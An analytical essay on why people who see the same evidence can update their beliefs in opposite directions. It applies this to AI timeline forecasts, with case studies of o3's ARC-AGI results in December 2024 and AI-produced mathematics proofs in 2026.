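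The distinction matters when it changes what people should investigate. Farah and George should study how much the cost of earlier results fell, how quickly, and whether the same savings are available again. If they agreed about costs and every likelihood and differed only in their original timelines, price data would not help settle their disagreement, and they would do better to compare their reasons for starting at 60% and 20%. If George rejected one of the figures in the table, they would need to argue about how developers come to win benchmarks.

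They can find out which kind of dispute they have by asking each other what the release would show if costs were certain to fall. If both say it would double the odds of short timelines, they disagree about costs. If George says an expensive win would count against short timelines even then, agreeing about costs won't lead him to interpret the release as she does.

Some background assumptions are easy to check. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, two managers see that an employee has scored 50 on an aptitude test. One knows that the maximum is 60 and thinks better of her, while the other assumes the score is a percentage and thinks worse of her. Checking the test manual would settle their disagreement. The future cost of AI is harder to establish, but it will become known.

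Farah and George use the same table of likelihoods, but some people disagree about the likelihoods too. The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed such people in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003), in a passage reproduced in the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009). He found that probability theory doesn't guarantee that a believer and a doubter will move closer together when they receive the same data. He pointed out that people usually learn only that someone has claimed an event happened. Scientists generally trust each other's reports, so they can agree quickly. People who think that reporters mainly want to indoctrinate them will explain a report by the reporter's motives, whether or not the event happened.

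Only one side's Bayesian network includes an arrow from the event to the report. An AI sceptic who thinks developers can produce any score they want by training for the test leaves out the arrow from real ability to the score. For that person, every score has a likelihood ratio of 1, and news about costs can't change that.

Jaynes went further and argued that a claim has the opposite of its intended effect on anyone who thinks deception is more likely than the claimed event. A reader of the blog post objected that even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true. The objection holds in the simplest case. If a developer would always announce a real breakthrough, and would announce one 80% of the time when it had none, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, so distrust weakens the evidence but doesn't reverse it. A claim lowers the probability that it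 is true only if the claimant is more likely to make it when it is false. Jaynes himself thought it was not obvious that distrust alone could prevent people from agreeing.

One could treat disagreement about which model is right as another difference in priors. This works only if each side gives the other's model some probability, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. In *Learning under Diverse World Views* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2020), people reason with simplified models that leave out different parts of the world, and exchanging views will often fail to give them common beliefs unless their models have enough in common.

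### When the news covers only one question

Farah and George's dispute shrank because they eventually learned about costs. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, studied what happens when all the public news concerns one question and people's private differences concern another. They ran an experiment with 48 undergraduates in groups of six. Each round used one of four urns, chosen at random. Every urn had one compartment of red and green balls and another of black and white balls, and each compartment held three balls of one colour to one of the other.

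The subjects had to bet on which of two groups the urn came from. Group 1 contained a mostly red-and-black urn and a mostly green-and-white urn. Group 2 contained a mostly red-and-white urn and a mostly green-and-black urn. Each subject privately saw one ball from the red-and-green compartment, and then everyone saw the same 14 further draws.

The private ball alone doesn't indicate the group, since each group has one mostly red urn and one mostly green one. Suppose the first public ball is black. A subject who saw red should now give Group 1 a probability of 62.5%, and a subject who saw green should give it 37.5%. If more public draws make it nearly certain that the urn is mostly black, the two probabilities approach 75% and 25%. The subjects therefore disagree more about the group as they come to agree that the urn is mostly black.

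The bets broadly followed this pattern. As the draws went on, disagreement became more frequent when every public draw came from the black-and-white compartment and less frequent when the public draws came from both compartments.

At the end of each game, the subjects saw the total of everyone's bets and could bet once more. If they had all been rational and had trusted the others to be rational too, the totals would have given them enough information to agree. But some disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 games. On average, subjects gave their own earlier bets more than twice the weight they gave other people's.

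About a fifth of the subjects accounted for most of this. They had favoured one group without reason straight after the private draw, and at the end they weighted their own bets over ten times as heavily as the others'. The remaining subjects showed no statistically significant bias. Andreoni and Mylovanov conclude that people discount information they have to infer from others' choices, but accept it when they see it directly.

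A published timeline is like one of these bets. A reader who knows only that George lowered his estimate to 9% has to guess what he thinks about costs, and may attribute the figure to poor judgement. Readers could learn more from George if he also published his probability that costs will fall.

The urns are an extreme case, because neither compartment is informative without the other. Andreoni and Mylovanov point out that the same thing can happen whenever a conclusion depends on comparing two quantities and people have different private views of one of them. Much of AI's economic effect depends on such a comparison, between what a system costs and what its work is worth. Suppose early reports put the cost of having an AI system do a job anywhere from $50 to $500, and a release then shows that it is $200. Someone who thinks the job is worth $400 becomes sure that firms will use the system,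 while someone who thinks it is worth $100 becomes sure that they won't.

### How a whole field can divide

Two people may diverge even if the field as a whole does not. If optimism about costs were equally common among people with short and long timelines, an expensive win would bring as many pairs together as it drove apart. In *Apparent Bias*, Benoît and Dubra (2019) ask when people on opposite sides of a question will systematically move apart. They call the background assumption an "ancillary matter", and they call evidence equivocal if it supports a proposition under one answer to the ancillary matter and counts against it under the other. The expensive benchmark win is equivocal because it favours short timelines if costs soon fall (0.6 to 0.3) and long ones if they stay high (0.1 to 0.4).

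Benoît and Dubra consider a population of experts who have all seen the same earlier evidence. They prove that new evidence divides the whole population along the lines of its existing opinions if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and resembles the earlier evidence. The earlier evidence matters because it has already sorted the experts into groups with different opinions.

Suppose Hana and Ivan both start with 40% on short timelines, but Hana puts the chance of falling costs at 90% and Ivan puts it at 10%. After one expensive win of the kind in the table, her estimate for short timelines rises to 54% and his falls to 20%. After a second, hers rises to 69% and his falls to 16%, assuming the two wins are independent once costs and timelines are fixed. Their different views of costs explain both their estimates after the first win and their opposite reactions to the second. But someone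 who met them between the two releases might well suspect bias, because each took the second win as confirmation of what they already thought.

A third win in a row would bring Ivan back up to 20%, because three straight wins are most likely if timelines are short and costs are falling. Beliefs in Benoît and Dubra's model also converge eventually, but at any point before then, another piece of equivocal evidence can still move people with strong opinions further apart.

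Benoît and Dubra apply their theory to a 1991 experiment by Plous. His subjects read about a false alarm that raised the United States' readiness for nuclear war for three minutes, until officials realised the mistake. Supporters of nuclear deterrence became more convinced that it was safe, and opponents became less convinced. Plous also asked subjects whether the breakdown or the safeguards working mattered more. Those who chose the safeguards tended to move towards thinking deterrence was safe, and those who chose the breakdown tended to move the other way.

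This fits the theory, but it also fits the rival explanation that people emphasised whichever fact suited their side. Benoît and Dubra warn against overstating the support from existing experiments, which weren't designed to test their theory.

The theory predicts that an unfamiliar kind of release will still divide people if its meaning depends on a question that played no part in their earlier opinions, but the split should not follow their timelines. Experts who have argued for years over the same kind of result should be especially likely to split according to their timelines. Knowing more about the evidence therefore doesn't prevent divergence if it leaves the ancillary question open.

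Benoît and Dubra suggest that people who want to reduce a lasting disagreement should often provide information on the ancillary matter first. In the falling-cost example, this would mean settling the question of costs before the next expensive result. If Farah and George had already known that costs would fall, they would have moved directly to 75% and 33% after the release, without first moving to 73% and 9%. This advice can't remove the difference in their original timelines, and they can follow it only if they know which background assumption divides them.

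People often disagree about several assumptions at once. Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, models a population whose members agree on how their beliefs are related and receive the same evidence, but start with different background beliefs. In his model, if the population's beliefs move apart overall, they also become correlated across questions, so people form factions. If observers with short timelines also tend to expect falling costs and wide transfer of skills, that pattern alone doesn't show that they formed their views out of loyalty to a group. Social trust and alliances, which the model leaves out, may also matter.

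### Five assumptions behind most readings

How people read an AI release often depends on five background assumptions. A person's view of one of them can weaken the evidence or reverse its direction. The difference matters because people who disagree only about the strength of the evidence will still update in the same direction.

Expectations about falling costs can reverse what people conclude from a release, as they did for Farah and George. People who seem to disagree about cost may be talking about different things unless they say how far they expect it to fall, by when, and for what. For example, one person may mean the price of repeating a result, while another means developers' total bills. That price can drop quickly while total bills rise, because developers use the savings to attempt harder tasks.

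A benchmark score matters for timelines mostly because of what it implies about other work. Suppose a high score has a 60% chance under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones if the skill transfers to other work, and a 50% chance under both if it doesn't. Someone who is 90% confident of transfer has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 in favour of short timelines, and someone who gives it 10% has a ratio of about 1.1. The sceptic still updates towards short timelines, but only slightly. Doubts about transfer would reverse the update only if a high score without transfer were more likely under long timelines, perhaps because developers specialise when their general methods have stalled.

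**Contamination.** A model is contaminated if its training included the test problems or very similar ones. Usually contamination only weakens a high score as evidence. But Benoît and Dubra identify a second kind of evidence that can make two people diverge, which they call unbalanced. Unbalanced evidence is more probable under one answer to the ancillary question than under the other, whether the proposition is true or false. A high score is unbalanced because contamination makes it more likely on any timeline.

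Suppose a contaminated model gets a high score 90% of the time, and a clean one does so 30% of the time if timelines are short and 10% if they are long. Two readers start with a 50% probability of short timelines. One thinks contamination has a 20% chance on either timeline, and a high score raises her estimate to 62%. The other suspects that developers resort to contamination when real progress is slow, so he gives contamination a 10% chance under short timelines and a 50% chance under long ones. The same score lowers his estimate to 42%, because it makes him much more suspicious that the model is contaminated. Jaynes described this kind of reversal, which occurs here only if the reader associates contamination with long timelines.

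**What the developer chose to report.** Suppose a release includes an excellent mathematics score, which is 1.5 times as probable under short timelines as under long ones, but no results on ordinary office work. One reader thinks the developer never tested office work, so she learns nothing from the omission and her likelihood ratio stays at 1.5. Another thinks the developer ran such a test and would have published any good result. If a good result had a 60% chance under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones, the chance of no good result was 40% under short timelines and 80% under long ones. Assuming the two tests are independent given the timeline, his ratio is 1.5 × 40/80, or 0.75, and he moves towards long timelines. The developer could settle this dispute by listing every test it ran.

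How much a release shortens someone's timeline depends on which bottleneck they think remains. Suppose transformative AI requires two advances that different teams are pursuing separately, and a release brings the expected date of the first forward from 2032 to 2028. Someone who expects the second in 2027 now expects transformative AI in 2028 instead of 2032. Someone who expects the second in 2035 still expects transformative AI in 2035. Tadepalli sees scarce data outside AI research as a remaining bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor see slow institutions as one.

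The second person's date would also move earlier if the first advance helped with the second, as better AI researchers might help to solve the shortage of data. It would move later if the developer had achieved the first advance by taking staff and chips away from work on the second. People who disagree about a remaining bottleneck therefore need to say what they expect to happen to it after the release, as well as how long they had expected it to last.

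## OpenAI's o3 and the ARC-AGI test, December 2024

OpenAI's o3 result on ARC-AGI closely resembles the expensive benchmark win in Farah and George's example. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, before releasing it. ARC-AGI is a puzzle test on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. o3 scored as much as 87.5%, at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. People who accepted the score soon disagreed about whether it brought AGI any closer.

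### What an ARC-AGI task asks

The computer scientist François Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later renamed ARC-AGI, to measure intelligence in humans and machines. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) describes a task that o3 failed, in which the solver has to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle the lines cross.

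Chollet's test is meant to measure how well a solver adapts to something new. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Melanie Mitchell (2024) lists the assumptions that attracted her to it. A solver should need only basic concepts, such as objects and symmetry, and little or no practice on similar puzzles. It should find each rule from one to four examples, ideally without much computation. A system that practises on hundreds of similar puzzles, or makes a thousand attempts at each one, goes against these assumptions.

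Chollet made 1,000 tasks by hand, published 800, and kept back two sets of 100. ARC Prize tests commercial models on one of these, the "semi-private" set, because the models run on their developers' servers and testing them could expose the tasks to those companies. An earlier estimate, based on some of the easier tasks, put average human performance at about 85%. Before 2024, no winner of an ARC competition had scored much above 35% on the fully private set. The best score rose to about 55% that year. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private set in September 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

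### Two runs and three prices

Chollet reported o3's results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested the model on the 100 semi-private tasks with 6 samples (independent attempts) per task and again with 1,024. As Mitchell understands the procedure, the system then gave its most common answer.

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
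|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens used on all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per task, December 2024 estimate | $20 | about $3,400 |
| Cost per task, March 2025 estimate | $200 | about $34,000 |
| Cost per task, December 2025 estimate | $27 | $4,560 |

The first two costs for the larger run are calculated from its token count, because ARC Prize did not initially publish a price for it. All three estimates are for the same two runs, but OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so ARC Prize had to assume one. Its first figures work out to about $60 per million tokens (short pieces of text). In March 2025 it switched to the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, about $600, and in December 2025 to that of o3-pro, $80. ARC Prize had also paid people to solve tasks, and knew that a person would solve one for about $5.

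The larger run used about 172 times as much computation as the smaller one, almost exactly the ratio of their sample counts (1,024 to 6). Samples averaged about 55,000 tokens in both runs, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. It raised the score by less than 12 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase in computation. The same gain roughly halved o3's error rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

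The philosopher Toby Ord preferred the less flattering description. In his essay *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, published by Forethought, he warns that such charts usually put computation on a logarithmic scale. A steady upward line looks like healthy progress, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of computation again.

OpenAI had also trained o3 on 300 of the 400 tasks in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so Chollet could not say how much of the score was due to it.

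### What people said about their timelines

Chollet called o3 a breakthrough and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need to change. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He gave no date for AGI, but he expected o3's abilities to become competitive with human work on price "within a fairly short timeline".

Mitchell gave no date either. She found o3's performance amazing but was not convinced that it had used the kind of abstract reasoning the test was meant to measure. Marcus responded the day after the announcement in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*. He called the best results truly impressive, but complained that o3 was "insanely expensive" and that OpenAI had shown little beyond mathematics, coding and puzzles. He said he was not claiming that AGI would never come, but he gave no date for it.

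The clearest statement of a shorter timeline came from tobycrisford, in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post *o3* (2024) on the Effective Altruism Forum. He called the ARC result a huge update. He had been persuaded by Chollet's argument that language models were unlikely to scale to AGI, mainly because Chollet had an unbeaten test to support it. He had previously given a fairly significant probability to AGI being impossible this century, but after the result he found it much less plausible that AGI was 100 years away.

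Chollet's praise for o3 seems to have influenced tobycrisford as much as the score did. He had opened the report half expecting Chollet to argue that o3 had beaten the test in a way that went against its spirit. Praise from a sceptic like Chollet was stronger evidence than the same words from OpenAI would have been.

Another commenter on the forum agreed that o3 was a concrete step towards AGI, but saw unsolved problems with planning, long projects and memory, and kept their timelines in the 2030s. Nikola Jurkovic, whose median for AGI was 2027, wrote in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024) that he had not updated much on o3 because his timelines were already short.

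In the LessWrong comments on the same post, *o3*, two people moved towards expecting faster progress but gave no dates. One wrote that the idea that "scaling is over" had been almost the last hope of avoiding mass unemployment. The other argued that human labour will keep its long-term value only if AI research hits an impenetrable wall, and that o3 had ruled out a few of the places where the wall might have been. The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also expected AI development to speed up in 2025.

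None of these people said that o3 had lengthened their timelines, so they did not report updating in opposite directions. In December 2024, some said that o3 favoured short timelines, and others said that it changed little. In terms of likelihood ratios, they disagreed about whether the figure was above 1 or close to 1.

Some observers may also have updated on other parts of the announcement. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems of which earlier models had solved 2%. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, the group that made the test, had expected a score that high to take about a year longer. Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* quotes him and Noam Brown of OpenAI, who was more excited by the FrontierMath result and thought people were reading too much into the ARC score.

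Even observers who agreed on the size of the step disagreed about how long it had taken. Jason Wei of OpenAI counted three months from o1 to o3. Mowshowitz thought four or five months was fairer, because OpenAI had announced o1 after testing its safety but announced o3 before doing so. A commenter on LessWrong pointed to rumours that OpenAI had a prototype of o1 by November 2023, over a year before it announced o3. The shortest of these intervals implies a pace of progress about four times faster than the longest.

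### Whether the price would fall

Optimists expected o3's costs to drop as those of earlier models had. The policy researcher Seb Krier, also quoted by Mowshowitz, said that critics of the cost were ignoring how quickly it would fall. Nat McAleese of OpenAI told readers to expect cheaper tokens, according to *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*, a newsletter article from the day of the announcement. He thought the important news was that OpenAI could now turn more computation into better results on a very large scale.

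Marcus cited an estimate that o3's best run had cost about 1,000 times as much as paying online workers to do the puzzles. But he wrote that o3 would not match the best science graduates even if it became 1,000 times cheaper. So unlike Farah and George, he and the optimists would still have disagreed even if they had agreed about costs.

Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed more directly about price. One expected the cost to fall by orders of magnitude within months, and said that if this proved impossible he would make a "massive update" against the approach of spending computation on each problem. The other replied that almost no AI milestone of the past ten years had become 1,000 times cheaper in five months, and gave GPT-4 and the game-playing program AlphaZero as examples.

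When Ord (2025) checked the price in April 2025, he wrote that many people had told him it would quickly come down, but it had gone up tenfold. He was referring to ARC Prize's new estimate of $200 per task. This was a fair reply to anyone who had treated the original $20 as a known price, but it wasn't evidence of a trend, because ARC Prize had only changed its assumption about what the December run had cost. The later cut to $27 wasn't evidence of a trend either.

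Later systems give a better indication. By the December 2025 estimate, o3's larger run cost $456,000 for 100 puzzles. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra completed ARC-AGI-3, a much harder test, for $19,000 to $26,000 in its best runs, about a twentieth as much. The tests differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how far the price of o3's own result fell. Still, the comparison favours Krier and McAleese over people who expected high scores to stay as expensive as o3's.

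### What the training tasks contributed

Marcus's second post, *o3 "ARC AGI" postmortem megathread*, was mostly about o3's training. He argued that a viewer of OpenAI's announcement would have thought o3 took the test after seeing only a few examples, as a person would, when it had in fact trained on what he believed were hundreds of public tasks. He also pointed out that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs left out an MIT system that had scored about halfway between o1 and o3. This omission made o3's lead over the rest of the field look larger than it was.

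Knight Lee's LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argued more narrowly that o3's training for the test was within the rules but made it misleading to compare o3 with language models that lacked such training. Lee still thought o3 was extremely impressive because of its FrontierMath score, which allowed a fairer comparison with other models.

OpenAI's Rythm Garg replied that the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's training data, that OpenAI had done no extra training at the end for this test, and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained the model. Mowshowitz added that the previous record-holders had trained on much more ARC material, much of it synthetic. He thought o3 deserved credit for using only 300 tasks and a very simple instruction.

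Both sides knew that testing the same model without training it on the 300 tasks would help to settle the matter. A score almost as high would mean the training had contributed little, while a much lower one would mean Marcus was right that the headline misled people. According to Marcus, Chollet publicly agreed that it would have been best to have results for a model without this training.

The nearest substitute is a different model that OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI, although its training data probably included some of the public tasks from the internet. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same semi-private tasks. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a reliable score.

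Marcus treated this as vindication. In *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*, he wrote that the best new score was no better than what an MIT group had achieved in November, and that he was getting "Theranos vibes", a reference to the company whose blood tests did not work. The comparison is too harsh, because ARC Prize had itself tested the December model and still described its scores as verified. But Marcus was right that customers could not buy the model OpenAI had demonstrated.

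The April results can't show how much the 300 tasks contributed, because OpenAI had also tuned the new model for chat, added vision and allowed it less computation. They do show that direct training on ARC was not the main reason reasoning models had overtaken GPT-4o. A model without that training scored 53%, while ordinary models that write out a single chain of reasoning tended to stop at about 30%. Someone who had attributed the whole jump from 5% to the training set should have moved back towards Chollet's reading, while someone who had expected the released model to score 75% should have moved towards Marcus's.

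### How much was brute force

ARC Prize had warned in September 2024 that a program could solve at least half of ARC-AGI by brute force, without AI. To beat the whole test this way, it would have to generate over 100 million candidate programs for each task. Ryan Greenblatt had scored 43% with only 2,048 programs per task, using GPT-4o to write them and checking each one against the examples.

To a reader who knew these results, 1,024 attempts per puzzle looked like more of the same. One sceptic on LessWrong thought a bill of thousands of dollars implied "brute force at extreme scale", which would work only on well-defined problems whose answers are easy to verify. Chollet disagreed. He wrote that no amount of computation would have got such scores from GPT-4, and that o3 had combined things it knew into a new solution during the test, which earlier language models could not do.

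The smaller run supports Chollet. With six attempts per task, o3 already scored 75.7%, far more than brute force had achieved. If the system chose its answers by a vote, as Mitchell believed, the larger run also differed from Greenblatt's method. One correct candidate among 2,048 is enough when a program can check them all, but in a vote the correct answer has to be more common than each of the wrong ones. Extra attempts therefore can't help a model that is guessing at random.

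The sceptics still had a point about what happened within each attempt. In 55,000 tokens, o3 could propose and discard many rules. Chollet suspected that it searched through possible chains of reasoning, with another model judging which were promising. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought Chollet was mistaken and that o3 might simply be one language model writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had not explained how o3 worked.

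Mitchell first wrote on Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. In her longer article, she instead called the method heuristic search, because a trained model was choosing what to try. She still thought that using so much computation broke one of the test's original assumptions.

Chollet's report gives another reason to be cautious about the score. A large combination of low-compute competition entries could by then reach 81% on the fully private tasks. Their designers had built them specifically for ARC, and nobody thought they were close to general intelligence. A high score was therefore possible without much general ability, and Chollet concluded that the test was nearing the end of its usefulness.

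### Whether the skill carried over

Even if o3 could really solve new grid puzzles, that might have told people little about how well it could do other work. Mitchell cited a DeepMind system that had learned to play the video game Breakout extremely well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the system did dramatically worse, because it had not learned what a paddle was. She wanted to see o3 tested on variations of the ARC tasks, and on the same concepts outside ARC.

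A commenter on LessWrong compared ARC to chess. Checking huge numbers of moves was enough to beat the world champion at chess, but it failed at Go, where the possibilities multiply much faster. If ARC is like chess, and scientific research is like Go or even harder to search, then o3's method would not work far beyond tasks like ARC. Another commenter replied that OpenAI had improved quickly on several kinds of task with checkable answers, so its training process could probably produce models far above human level on such tasks. The two mostly agreed about ARC itself but differed on how much of the world's work resembles it.

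The researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar offered a different explanation of the jump. Language models did much worse on large grids, but people did not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He argued that o3 was the first model that could reliably read grids of the usual size. If so, part of the jump came from better perception. That would make o3 a smaller advance than it looked, but it would also mean that earlier models may have reasoned better than their low scores suggested.

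Later evidence on whether o3's gains carried over to other tasks was mixed. The released o3 beat METR's trend on software tasks, so the new methods were useful for more than puzzles. But in August 2025, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that he thought the year's data were consistent with a one-time jump at o3's release followed by progress closer to the historical average. Mowshowitz had foreseen something similar in December 2024, when he wrote that OpenAI had got from o1 to o3 largely by spending over $1,000 on a task and could make only a few more jumps that way.

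By early 2026 the slowdown had ended and time horizons were growing faster again. That year AI systems also proved famous open conjectures, though a computer can check a proof, just as it can check an ARC answer. The optimists were right that the approach would go much further on problems of this kind. Its success there is weaker evidence about work with no clear right answer, which Marcus had asked to see.

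### Chollet's forecast and the later tests

In his report, Chollet made a forecast for ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test with the same format. Early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% even with a great deal of computation, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium. Both scores are far below 30%, which fits the forecast, but ARC Prize had tested a different model with less computation than Chollet had in mind.

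*OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, soon counted the low score among several reasons to doubt very near-term AGI, along with hallucinations and slow progress on planning. But ARC Prize had designed the new tasks to be easy for people and hard for AI. A low first score was therefore likely whether timelines were short or long, so by itself it had a likelihood ratio close to 1. How quickly scores then rose would be more informative, and the post did recommend watching results on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 over the coming years.

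Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in September 2026 Astra reached 62.7% in the same standard set-up. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the rise from below 1% took at most a little over a year. Language models had needed four years to get from 0% to 5% on the first ARC test, so by the measure the sceptical post proposed, progress had become much faster.

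Chollet's reading has held up best. He said that o3 was a real advance but not AGI, that its price would fall, and that people could still design simple tasks it would fail. Later events supported each of these claims. Marcus was right to distrust a demonstration that outsiders could not repeat, and to say that o3 was unreliable beyond the kinds of problem OpenAI had shown. His objection about cost has held up less well. These events don't establish when AGI will arrive, and neither man gave a date in December 2024, so their timelines can't be compared.

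Few people announced that they had changed their minds. ARC Prize corrected its prices and added a note about the different model, but left Chollet's assessment as it was. Marcus ended with less trust in OpenAI than before. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter said in 2025 that the result had seemed more exciting before they learned that o3 had made over 1,000 attempts and written about 43 million words per puzzle. These details had been available since December 2024, so the commenter's view changed because they read beyond the headline.

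The same commenter reminded tobycrisford of the 3% score on ARC-AGI-2, and of Chollet's later remark that passing the first test showed only that a system had more than zero "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Tobycrisford accepted both points but kept his update. He had doubted that such models could have any fluid intelligence, so he thought the step from none to some was the important one, and that the remaining question was how easily it would scale.

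## The mathematics results of 2026 and what they cost

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof found by about 10,000 AI agents working together, and in October it published hundreds of results, most of which had taken one agent a few hours each. Computers have checked many of the proofs, so observers argued less about whether the achievement was real than they had over o3. They still disagreed about what it implied for AI in general.

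### One proof from 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it does not. A fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can form a vortex that shrinks as its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

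OpenAI began training the model on August 28. On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof about Navier–Stokes and others to look for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and used its coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

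The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems they tried. OpenAI published no price, but its executives told reporters that the solution had cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run, so the company's costs could be higher or lower.

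Some of the credit is in dispute. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says its proofs differ significantly from theirs. In its announcement, OpenAI said it was unlikely, but not impossible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. This matters for timelines, as contamination does, because the more the agents drew on other people's unpublished ideas, the less their proof shows about what AI can discover.

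### 372 problems out of about 4,000

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that report solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that this much thinking would cost $100 to $1,000, far too little to pay for 10,000 agents.

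Observers can judge the release by the number of successes or by the success rate. The AI system made progress on 372 open mathematics problems, including some of the best known in their fields, which was about 9% of the problems it tried. OpenAI reports a full solution for only 63% of the 372, so its rate of full solutions is about 6%.

A proof that a computer has checked is correct however many other problems the system failed to solve. In many other kinds of research, 372 successes in 4,000 attempts would be suspicious, because some of the successes would be due to chance. Here the number of attempts gives no reason to doubt the checked results, but it indicates how reliable the system is and how much each success costs when the failed attempts are included.

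A low success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the problems were. Leech and colleagues call the October rate "insanely impressive" but note that it is below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI may have moved on to a harder list, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model had become worse. Mathematicians had not solved any of these problems before, so there is no human success rate to compare with the 9%.

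Some failures are also temporary. In September OpenAI's agents worked on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread, before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. One of the October papers rules out exceptions to the hypothesis in a quarter of the region where they could lie, and in November AI helped prove the hypothesis. OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for that October paper, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took much more than three hours of computation. The average therefore understates how much computation some of the most important results took.

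In August OpenAI published solutions to ten open problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems to get them, a success rate of about 2%, and found this "a lot less shiny" than large progress on one famous problem chosen in advance. Six days after the post, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result. The company had chosen its main targets for their fame before it knew which would succeed, and it had solved one of the six open Millennium problems. theHigherGeometer wrote only about mathematics and drew no conclusion about timelines.

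### What observers concluded

OpenAI drew the broadest conclusion, writing that "we are now in the next period of AI progress" and that the Navier–Stokes result was further evidence of this. The company would have had a reason to say so whatever it privately expected, so its opinion adds little to the proof. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model's pace surprised the company's own mathematicians. This is more useful because it concerns what well-informed people had expected. By September 21 the model had solved more than 100 open problems.

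Mowshowitz also generalised from mathematics. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, about the August release, he wrote, "Math is getting easier. AI is getting more capable." He recalled that people used to gloat over how bad language models were at mathematics. Leech and colleagues point out that five years ago all AI systems struggled with simple primary-school word problems. In both arguments, a weakness that once looked fundamental disappeared quickly, so other weaknesses might too.

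In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus refused to draw a conclusion. He wrote that the system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or could just be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He could not tell which, because OpenAI had not described the model's design, its training or the procedure it followed. He also complained that nothing was known about the failure rate, although OpenAI had published the number of problems tried. Marcus treated the release as having a likelihood ratio close to 1 until he knew more, and did not argue that it favoured long timelines.

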